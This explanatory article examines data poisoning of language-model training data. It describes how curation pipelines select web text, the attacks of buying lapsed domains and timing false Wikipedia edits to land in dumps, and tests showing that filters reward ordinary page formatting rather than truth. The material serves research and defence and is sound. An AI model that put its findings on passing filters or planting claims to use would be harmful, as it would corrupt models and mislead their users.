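# Can poisoned web text gain influence over language models by imitating trusted sources?

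## How web text is selected for training, and which signs of trust can be copied

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on trillions of words, most of them from web pages. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge of the world. Shorter later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Almost anyone can publish a web page, and nobody reads all of the pretraining text. Someone who wants a model to repeat a false claim can therefore publish the claim online and hope that developers collect it.

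Security researchers call this data poisoning. OWASP, a non-profit software-security foundation, includes it in a list of risks as *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, and defines it broadly as tampering with training data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so testing may well miss the backdoor. Belief manipulation has no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to assert or prefer something whenever the subject comes up. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of poisoning with text that praised one aircraft maker, car maker or vaccine over its rival. Such claims compete with everything else in the training data on the same subject,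 so it might matter how reputable their source appears.

Poisoned text can also reach users without any training. Many assistants search the web while they compose an answer, a process called retrieval, and the pages they fetch can shape the answer. A poisoned page can have this effect as soon as the search tool finds it, whereas text used in pretraining affects only a later model, where its influence remains.

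On either route, an attacker may try to improve the odds of success by imitating a trusted source, using a similar web address, the layout of an encyclopedia, academic citations or the name of a hospital. Features like these, which a filter, a model or a person uses to judge a source, are called credibility signals. In pretraining, they help the attacker only if some step between the web and the model uses them, and several of the most familiar ones are lost early in that process.

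### From web page to training set

Developers often treat their selection methods as trade secrets, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, observed when they released FineWeb, an open collection from the company Hugging Face. The best view therefore comes from open projects. One of the fullest accounts is that of Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who describe step by step how the Allen Institute for AI reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to a training set. (Developers call such a sequence of steps a curation pipeline.)

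The documents came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit foundation. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the pages were at addresses the crawler had never visited. Olmo 3 drew on 104 such archives, up to the end of 2024.

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code from which a browser draws it. An extraction program then strips the code and is designed to keep only the main text, without navigation bars, hidden elements or visual styling. Extraction programs differ in what they treat as main text, so whether a page is kept often depends on which program is used. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same crawl and applied identical filters to each output. Of the pages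 that passed the filters, 61% did so with only one of the three extractors.

Rule-based filters come next. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then drops documents that are very short or very long, heavy in symbols, repetitive or full of stock spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies each document's language, and the pipeline keeps the English ones. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The rules measure surface form. FineWeb's version discards a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation.

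Much of what remains consists of copies. Exact matching cut the Olmo 3 pool to 12.8 billion documents, and a search for near-copies and repeated passages brought it down to 9.7 billion. The near-copy search matters here because one crude form of imitation is to reproduce a trusted page with a few words changed. FineWeb's method breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the probability of a match is

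1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 56% at a similarity of 0.70, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. A close copy and its original will therefore usually land in the same cluster, and only one document per cluster survives. Penedo and colleagues keep one at random. Ettinger and colleagues keep the one with the latest crawl date. Neither rule favours the original publisher.

A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores the remaining documents by how closely they resemble examples its makers judged good. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on roughly 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of web text, and reports that keeping only the top-scoring 10% worked best. The classifier is very simple and relies on words and pairs of words. Its good examples were instruction-and-answer texts and popular posts from a Reddit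 forum that explains things to laypeople. The language model trained on text selected this way averaged 41.0 on a set of standard tests, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Olmo 3 uses the same two sources of good examples and adds chat transcripts.

FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from FineWeb, based on educational value. A large language model gave 460,000 pages up to five points each, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the scores. The scoring instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, a clear and consistent style and detailed reasoning, but no point depends on whether the page is true or who wrote it. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text by subject, likewise lists DCLM (the collection built in *DataComp-LM*) and the older C4 as not assessing factual accuracy.

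The last step is mixing. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. They then set how often each tier should appear in training, so that some documents appeared more often than others, which is called upsampling. Their example curve drops the lowest-scoring 40% of text and includes the top 5% seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, or 1.2% of the number the crawler had fetched, though duplicates accounted for much of the loss.

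Training data often leaves out useful pages too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) trained classifiers to pick out factual documents, then checked how many useful pages from the top five search results were in the final selection. Only 35% were. Filters had discarded 24%, and 41% had never been in the raw collection.

### Where each sign of trust counts

| Signal | Where it is used | After text extraction | Can an outsider copy it? |
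|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Crawling; blocklists; choice of special sources; in some experiments, a label shown to the model | Kept in a separate field, outside the text | Only as a lookalike |
| Page format | Indirectly, by rules and classifiers that respond to text layout | Headings, lists and tables survive unevenly; styling is lost | Yes |
| Register (style of prose) | Quality classifier; the model itself | Survives | Yes |
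| Citations and named institutions | Quality classifier, as ordinary words; the model itself | Wording survives; link targets usually do not | Yes |
| Dates and authors | Seldom used in selection | A byline may survive as text; structured tags usually do not | Yes |
| Incoming links | Crawler | Never part of the page | Partly |

The filters use a page's address mainly to exclude it, through the blocklist. The address counts in a page's favour when developers add a source by name. Olmo 3 takes Wikipedia, scientific papers from the arXiv repository and GitHub code from separate collections, so a page that copies Wikipedia's layout does not thereby join the Wikipedia component. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the pretraining mix. The mix includes 2.51 billion of the 3.69 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) available from them, while an anonymous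 page in the top quality tier can receive several times as many repetitions as Wikipedia text. A later, much shorter training stage restores some of the balance by adding 3 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers built from Wikipedia.

How much of a page's formatting survives is partly a side effect of the software that processes it. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), an independent researcher's survey of training collections, describes several such effects. C4's filter kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation, which discarded nearly every heading. Meta's Llama 3 team, by contrast, deliberately removed Markdown, the light notation that marks headings and lists, because they found it harmful in a model trained mainly on web text. This trend may be reversing. *AICC* (2025) describes a newer extractor, itself a language model, that preserves document structure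 and improves results on standard tests. If developers adopt such tools widely, more of a copied layout will reach the model.

Training pipelines often do not record a page's author or publication date. *CORTEX* compares its own pipeline with FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds that none of those four extracts page metadata. Resiliparse, the extractor used by DCLM and Olmo 3, does not reliably recover publication dates. FineWeb stores each page's address and crawl date, but has no field for its author or publication date. An attacker can put any publication date on a page, but cannot set the crawl date, which comes from Common Crawl. The crawl date shows only that the page was online at that time.

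Common Crawl (2026) guides its crawler with two scores based on incoming links, so links affect selection before anyone examines the text. PageRank gives a domain a high score when other high-scoring domains link to it. Harmonic centrality adds up 1/*d* over all other domains, where *d* is the distance in links between each one and the domain being scored, so a domain close to many others scores well. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, networks of spam pages that link to one another can inflate PageRank, while harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate. Common Crawl also notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler is designed to obey sites' exclusion rules and avoid overloading their servers.

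Links were once used to filter training text too. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net votes, which served as a rough form of human endorsement. But when Li, Fang and colleagues kept the top 20% of pages by PageRank, the resulting model scored 26.1 on their tests, compared with 27.5 for rule-based filtering alone and 30.2 when they selected pages with a word-based classifier. Modern filters largely select pages by how they are written rather than by who vouches for them, and an outsider can copy writing far more easily than a web of links.

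### Forging, takeover and the assumed attacker

Forgery means imitating a trusted source's signals without controlling the source, while takeover means gaining control of all or part of the source, so that the signals are real. A fake medical site written in the style of a public health agency is a forgery. An attacker who buys a real agency's lapsed domain has taken over its address and incoming links. A comment posted under a genuine article is a limited takeover, since the attacker controls a few lines of a page whose address and reputation belong to someone else.

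Forgeries and takeovers call for different defences. Checking that a page came from the address it displays exposes a forgery but not a takeover. To catch a takeover, a developer would need fuller provenance, meaning a verifiable record of who published a text, where and when, and whether it has changed since.

Graf and colleagues describe an outside attacker who can read and publish on the web like anyone else, but who does not control which pages a crawler visits and has no access to the developer's code, training data or model weights. The attacker can, however, download and run the filters that open projects release. This assumption excludes dishonest employees and data suppliers, who would have little need to imitate trusted sources.

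### Three meanings of "more weight"

Suppose an attacker publishes one false claim on two pages, one plain and one dressed up as the work of a trusted source. The second page might gain weight in training because filters keep it and drop the plain one. It might gain weight because the sampling rule repeats it more often. Or the model might learn more from it each time, even when both pages appear equally often. As a rough guide, these effects multiply:

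expected influence ≈ probability of being kept × number of repetitions × effect per exposure

For comments on other people's pages, Graf and colleagues calculated the first term by multiplying the share of pages with comment sections (3.4%), the chance that a comment survives extraction (71.9%) and the chance that the page then passes the filters (5.5%), which gives about 0.13%. If imitating a trusted source made a page more likely to pass the filters, this result would rise in proportion.

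Olmo 3 caps repetition at seven, and Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that returns diminish rapidly after a handful of repeats. Repetition also depends on how duplicates are removed. FineWeb removes near-copies within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that Common Crawl captures in ten different months may appear ten times. Olmo 3 removes exact copies across all crawls, so the same page counts once if it hasn't changed. A well-linked domain that the crawler visits often would therefore gain repetition in FineWeb but little or none in Olmo 3.

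The effect per exposure is the least certain term. In ordinary pretraining, a model is not given a page's web address, so it could respond only to signs within the text. Metadata conditioning changes this by putting information about a document, such as its web domain, before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this for the first 90% of training, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests that the domain carries information about a page's format and quality. Under another proposed mechanism, implicit meta-learning, a model learns to absorb more from text with marks that proved useful earlier in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens at a scale that would help a forger.

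### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single study follows a forged page from publication to a change in a model's answers. A demonstration of takeover shows that an attacker could have placed text in a trusted source, but not that a model would have learned anything from it. Audits of filters are easy to run, since anyone can score true and false text with the released classifiers and compare the results, but those results are precise only for the classifiers tested. Graf and colleagues, who relied on Common Crawl and one open pipeline, caution that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ in scope, frequency and filtering. Even a page that passes every filter may have no effect on the model's answers.

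Training experiments can measure that effect directly. Researchers train two models on data that differ only in a source label or writing style, then ask both the same questions. Some use a shortcut called synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on generated documents that all assert one claim. In either case, the researchers usually choose how much text to add and put it straight into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get it past a crawler and filters. The models also tend to be small. The largest that Graf and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

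In studies of existing models and real campaigns, researchers avoid that artificiality but cannot control the cause. Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model trained on, and an assistant with web search may have fetched a page rather than learned from it in training. Common Crawl says the domains at the top of its link rankings, including Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that language models cite most often. It lists genuine authority, overrepresentation in training data, strong performance in live search, or a combination of these as possible reasons, which citation counts alone cannot distinguish.

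## Demonstrations that genuinely trusted sources can be taken over

Most research on data poisoning assumes that an attacker can change the training data, and studies how the change would affect the model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could change the data in the first place. It identifies two weaknesses in the way large datasets reach the people who train on them. Either one can give an attacker brief or lasting control of a source that the dataset's makers already trust.

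### Web addresses that change hands

The first weakness affects datasets that are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, lists the addresses of about five billion images, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems, so the makers publish only the list. Anyone who wants the images downloads them from the original websites, which may have changed since the list was compiled. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads from it see different content at the same address.

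The gap is most dangerous when a website has a new owner. A domain's holder must pay to renew it, and if the registration lapses, anyone can buy the name. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten published datasets, each time from two separate data centres, and counted a domain as lapsed only if all four lookups found no record. They then used registrars' prices to calculate how many images a buyer with $1,000 could control, and later added three datasets released in 2023.

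The table gives their results for six of the thirteen. Its last column shows whether the maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that reveals any change to the file.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On lapsed domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after disclosure |
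| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after disclosure |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | No, approximate fingerprints only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after disclosure |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | No |

Older datasets generally had more lapsed domains, but new ones had some too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day someone could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by spending $1,000 on lapsed domains. Its makers had spent nearly a year compiling it, long enough for the registrations of some domains collected early on to lapse.

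In the study's best-known result, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. The researchers ranked domains by the number of images per dollar and did not measure reputation, so the cheapest domains could well have belonged to defunct shops or hobby sites. A hospital or a newspaper is presumably less likely to let its main address lapse, but reputable organisations do sometimes lose domains this way. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier cases in which attackers bought the lapsed domains of closed banks and of suppliers of website code.

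To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of the ten and recorded the requests they received. Their server answered every image request with "not found", so downloaders received no altered content. A notice on each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

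"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. The test replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained a model that matches pictures with words. The model mislabelled the chosen picture as intended for 60% of the targets. In a second test, an image-safety filter wrongly flagged a harmless picture in 90% of cases. These are strong results for so little data, but they concern images, and a false statement in text may behave differently.

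The list-based weakness also applies less directly to text. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so every developer who uses a given crawl receives the same copy. A lapsed domain is still a risk, because a later crawl may record the new owner's text under the old address while other sites still link to it. Carlini and colleagues add that web crawls have no trusted original to compare the new version with.

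A change of content is also not a useful warning by itself, because web content changes constantly for innocent reasons. When the researchers downloaded LAION-400M again in August 2022, they found 183 million modified images, nearly half the dataset. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) points to the same difficulty with text. It examined what happens when software fetches cited web pages again to check whether they still support the claims that cite them. Of 274 apparent changes of content, 217 (79%) were error messages, parked domains, blocked requests or incomplete pages.

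### Copies of an encyclopedia that anyone can edit

Wikipedia discourages developers from crawling its live pages and instead publishes complete copies of its articles at regular intervals. Volunteers quickly remove most vandalism from the live site, but a false edit that is present when an article is copied stays in the copy. Correcting the live page an hour later does not change the copy that a model is trained on. Carlini and colleagues call this second weakness frontrunning, and found the copying regular enough for an outsider to predict its timing.

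Because they thought editing Wikipedia would be unethical, the researchers used its public records instead. In 18 months of edit history, they found the edits whose comments marked them as reversions and measured how long the rejected text had stayed up. They combined these times with records of earlier copies of the site and estimated that 6.5% of false edits to English Wikipedia could last long enough to be included in a copy.

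The 6.5% figure is better understood as an average success rate, though later documents often present it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. An attacker would have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of them, and Wikipedia would block the account long before it finished. Carlini and colleagues say that poisoning on this scale is unlikely ever to happen. For an attacker targeting a single article, however, the estimate is probably low, because it rests on cautious assumptions and allows only one attempt.

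Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often more exposed. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, with estimates from 0.95% to 25.3% and a median of 8.2%. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because they have less other text to choose from.

### What changed after the disclosure

The researchers informed the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with hashes of the original images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. The check is optional, partly because it discards images with harmless changes as well as malicious ones. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon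 RefinedWeb) had no hashes.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the list-based attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Both points are fair. The weakness is easy to remove for a fixed list of files, but many maintainers had not done so.

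Government agencies now treat both weaknesses as established. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, calls them "viable threats" and repeats the $60 and 6.5% figures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, still lists lapsed hosting domains as a danger. Both cite the 2023 research, so they are not evidence that its figures still hold.

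Wikipedia's copying process has changed somewhat since Carlini and colleagues studied it. Their contacts at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared. In January 2026 Wikimedia stopped making mid-month copies, leaving one a month, as staff recorded in a public work ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). They also released a new export system, which they described as more stable. An earlier ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the system's purpose as guaranteed service levels. Neither ticket mentions poisoning or the review period that Carlini and colleagues had recommended before each copy is released.

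The change is also incomplete. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now labels the older text exports as deprecated, but staff said in the January ticket that they had no plans to remove the old system's main export of articles. The 6.5% estimate may therefore be too high or too low for the current arrangement. Wikipedia text can still reach language models through copies. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia data to other organisations, offers a copy in English and French specifically for machine learning, and updated it in May 2026.

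### Why checking the address does not help

Suppose a developer accepted pages only from approved domains, rejected lookalike addresses and required a valid security certificate. A forged hospital website would fail the first check and probably the second, but the hospital's real domain would pass all three even if a stranger had bought it after the registration lapsed. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for the domains they bought, because this kind of certificate confirms only that someone controls the domain, not who they are or whether they are honest.

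A false edit to Wikipedia gives an attacker an even greater advantage, because it arrives in the official download and so enters the separate Wikipedia component of the training set. It may also pass through fewer filters. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the developers of the original OLMo models did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic language. Checking a hash would not detect the false edit, because the hash would match the official copy, which includes the edit.

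To find past attacks on image datasets, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both their images and their owner since the dataset's release. Among CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one clear match, which a speculator had bought and filled with advertisements. A stricter comparison flagged two more, but their owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them. The researchers found no sign of an attack in CC-3M or LAION-400M. Their search required knowing what the images originally looked like, and developers usually don't have that kind of information about ordinary web pages. For web crawls in general, the NSA calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient".

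### How much a takeover could reach

However, any one trusted source supplies only a small share of training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated that tampering with Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of the original OLMo dataset, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of it and they took 6.5% of Wikipedia to be vulnerable. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. If 6.5% of Wikipedia is again taken to be vulnerable, an attacker could poison about 0.004% of the documents, or one in 23,000. The drop is large, although the two results are not strictly comparable because one counts text and the other documents. Both also assume that the attacker edits all of Wikipedia.

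Repetition does not make up for Wikipedia's small share of the training data in Olmo 3. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers have often shown Wikipedia to models more than once, whereas the Olmo 3 pretraining mix leaves some of it out. Wikipedia made up far more of the training data for earlier models. Its English edition supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. A small overall share can still understate Wikipedia's influence on obscure subjects, where a Wikipedia article may be one of the few documents a model ever sees.

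Poisoned text on an ordinary website that has been taken over must also get through extraction and quality filtering, where a respected address would help it little. Graf and colleagues point out that neither Carlini's team nor Zhang's followed poisoned text through these steps.

Wikipedia's editors are also a real defence. Carlini and colleagues found that about half of the reversions on English Wikipedia came within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Those figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out false claims that nobody noticed. A plausible sentence with a respectable citation could stay in an article, and in every new copy, for much longer than obvious vandalism.

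## What filters accept when their rules are tested on bad text

A false edit to Wikipedia has to get past human editors, but no one reads an ordinary web page before it enters a training set, so any protection has to come from the curation pipeline. Several research teams have tested these pipelines on bad text, from fluent falsehoods to computer-generated nonsense. Whether the text passed depended heavily on how it looked and hardly at all on whether it was true.

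### How a quality classifier learns

A quality classifier is trained on two sets of text, one good and one ordinary. Labeling millions of documents by hand would take too long, so developers usually label them by source. They count everything in a chosen reference collection as good and a random sample of the web as ordinary. OpenAI built the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, this way.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from the published description. Their good pile held 240 million words, a third each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The ordinary pile held 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier itself was a logistic regression, which turns word counts into a probability:

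P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* measures how often one word or phrase occurs in the document, each *w* is the weight of that phrase, and *b* is a constant. Training gives a phrase a positive weight if it is more typical of the reference collection than of the wider web. The rebuilt classifier classified new text correctly 91.7% of the time.

This procedure doesn't check whether a text is true. The label records where a text came from, and the weights record which words are common there. "This drug lowers blood pressure" and "this drug raises blood pressure" differ by one word, and both words are common in medical writing, so the two sentences would get almost the same score.

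Gururangan and colleagues tested this by scoring 9,900 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). This doesn't prove that the two groups are the same, but with this many articles a large difference would have been obvious. If the test used all of them, a p-value of 0.085 means that the two cumulative score distributions were never more than about two percentage points apart. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate stories, so the result is weaker evidence about individual false claims.

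Other features had much larger effects. In 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, doubling the length of an article raised its score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. An article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Among essays from a test of English as a foreign language, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

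The newer classifiers behind DCLM, Olmo 3 and FineWeb-Edu learn from different examples but in much the same way. They give higher scores to text that resembles a helpful answer or teaching material, whether or not it is accurate.

### Deliberately wrong text in four pipelines

Some website owners who object to AI companies' crawlers now run software that feeds those crawlers rubbish. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested published pipelines on the output of three such tools. This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied poisoned Wikipedia text.

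Poison Fountain is a data-poisoning service. Participating websites forward crawlers' requests to it, and it returns newly generated text or code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors. One sample is a baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler traps, which waste a crawler's time with endless linked pages. Nepenthes fills its pages using a Markov generator, a program that picks each word based on what followed the previous words in some source text. The phrases look right, but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages contain titles, metadata and links but no article.

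The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, 968 of them text and 1,003 code. They generated 2,000 Iocaine pages and two sets of 2,000 Nepenthes pages, one based on old books and the other on web text. For comparison, they used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub, genuine technical documentation, and samples of finished training collections.

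Three members of the team checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand for errors. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. Faulty logic was the most common defect, and 41.8% of the text documents stated a fabricated fact. They did not check genuine code or web pages, which also contain mistakes, so there is no comparable defect rate for ordinary material.

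StarCoder2, a pipeline for source code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, almost as much as the 95.0% it kept of the ordinary GitHub files. Of the audited files that it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2's rules check for duplicates, automatically generated files, very long lines and too few letters and digits, and Poison Fountain's code is not unusual in any of these respects. StarCoder2 collects code from public repositories rather than web pages, so the test assumes that someone has uploaded the defective code to one.

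Results for text varied much more. The table shows the share of each sample that survived each complete pipeline.

| Sample | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
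| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's false text did much worse than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and about equally well in C4. Among the unfiltered pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Both pipelines seem to favour Poison Fountain when it is compared with unfiltered pages in all languages, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English and all of these pipelines discard other languages.

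However, FineWeb removed the Poison Fountain text for reasons unrelated to whether it was true. One rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb removed even more of the genuine documentation, keeping 0.3% of it compared with 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in the same style.

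DCLM's result is the strongest evidence on the other side. The full pipeline kept 0.1% of the false text, or about one document in 968. It removed the text for the wrong reason, but that hardly matters to someone trying to plant a claim. However, DCLM rejects nearly everything. It kept 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl and only 1.2% of the text that FineWeb had already accepted. It also kept a larger share of Nepenthes's nonsense than of Poison Fountain's readable prose.

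Zhang and colleagues then ran DCLM's quality classifier without the rules that normally come before it. It scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The Poison Fountain text is mostly technical prose and the real pages are a random mixture, so genre could explain much of the gap. Still, a classifier that recognised errors would not have produced this gap. The same classifier scored 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above the threshold, although they contain no article. In the full pipeline, language detection and simple rules had already removed all of Iocaine's pages.

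Protection that depends on genre may not last, because developers have good reasons to stop discarding technical pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, calculates that the usual rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its technical web collections. Reflection therefore sorts mathematics, code and science pages into separate streams and designs filters for each. In such a pipeline, text in the style of Poison Fountain would face the specialised filters instead of the general-purpose rules. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a pipeline.

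The researchers also tested more capable readers by giving six language models the same written criteria as the human auditors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. The models did best on errors they could check locally, such as a function that doesn't exist, and missed more of the faults that require reading a whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so better ones may well do better, but running them over billions of pages would be expensive.

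### How much format matters

FineWeb's pipeline accepted a surprisingly high 69.1% of the archived pages from one crawler trap that a blogger had built at home. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format, filled it with their own Markov text, and changed one property at a time.

FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the rebuilt pages, but only 16.4% after the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. The text was equally meaningless in both versions, so the punctuation alone accounted for the difference. C4, which also has a rule about final punctuation, kept 49.2% of the pages with the punctuation and 7.4% without it. DCLM rejected every page in both versions because its classifier gave low scores to this particular text, which imitated nineteenth-century scientific prose.

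These pages passed because they were laid out in ordinary paragraphs. They did not imitate a trusted source, as they carried no institution's name or forged address. Looking like a normal page seems to be enough to get past filters of this kind, and imitating a trusted source adds little that the rules could detect.

The researchers also ran poisoned examples from three earlier attacks, and their clean originals, through the same filters. Other teams had already shown that these poisoned examples change a model's behaviour. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. The attacks targeted a review classifier, a code-completion tool and the later training of an assistant, so the teams had not designed the examples to pass as web pages.

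### A page of nonsense in a released dataset

Simulated pipelines can differ from real ones, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in real crawl data. They identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had publicly disclosed as serving this output. In the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of those addresses and another 4,353 from two other sites run by Iocaine's developer.

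Nearly all of this came from crawler traps. Poison Fountain contributed 14 documents, all from its developer's own address, and the one independent deployment the team checked did not appear in the archive. The tools' output can clearly reach Common Crawl, but there is little evidence so far that many websites serve it.

FineWeb contains pages collected up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Nepenthes was already running, and Common Crawl had captured 53 of its pages in four crawls that year. The researchers searched the FineWeb text from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. The page is disconnected nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its recorded collection time matches Common Crawl's to the second.

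One page is about what the simulation predicts. The two crawls held 36 of the captured pages, and the team's copy of the FineWeb pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so the expected number is 1.1. A single nonsense page among hundreds of millions would not noticeably affect a model, but it confirms the simulated survival rate in a dataset that people actually use, at least for this tool.

### Comments and advertisements on other people's pages

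An attacker can add text to someone else's page instead of building a convincing one. Graf and colleagues took three measurements to reach their estimate of 0.13% for comments.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Working only on stored copies of the pages, they replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction program preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments. Rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the resulting pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives the 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.

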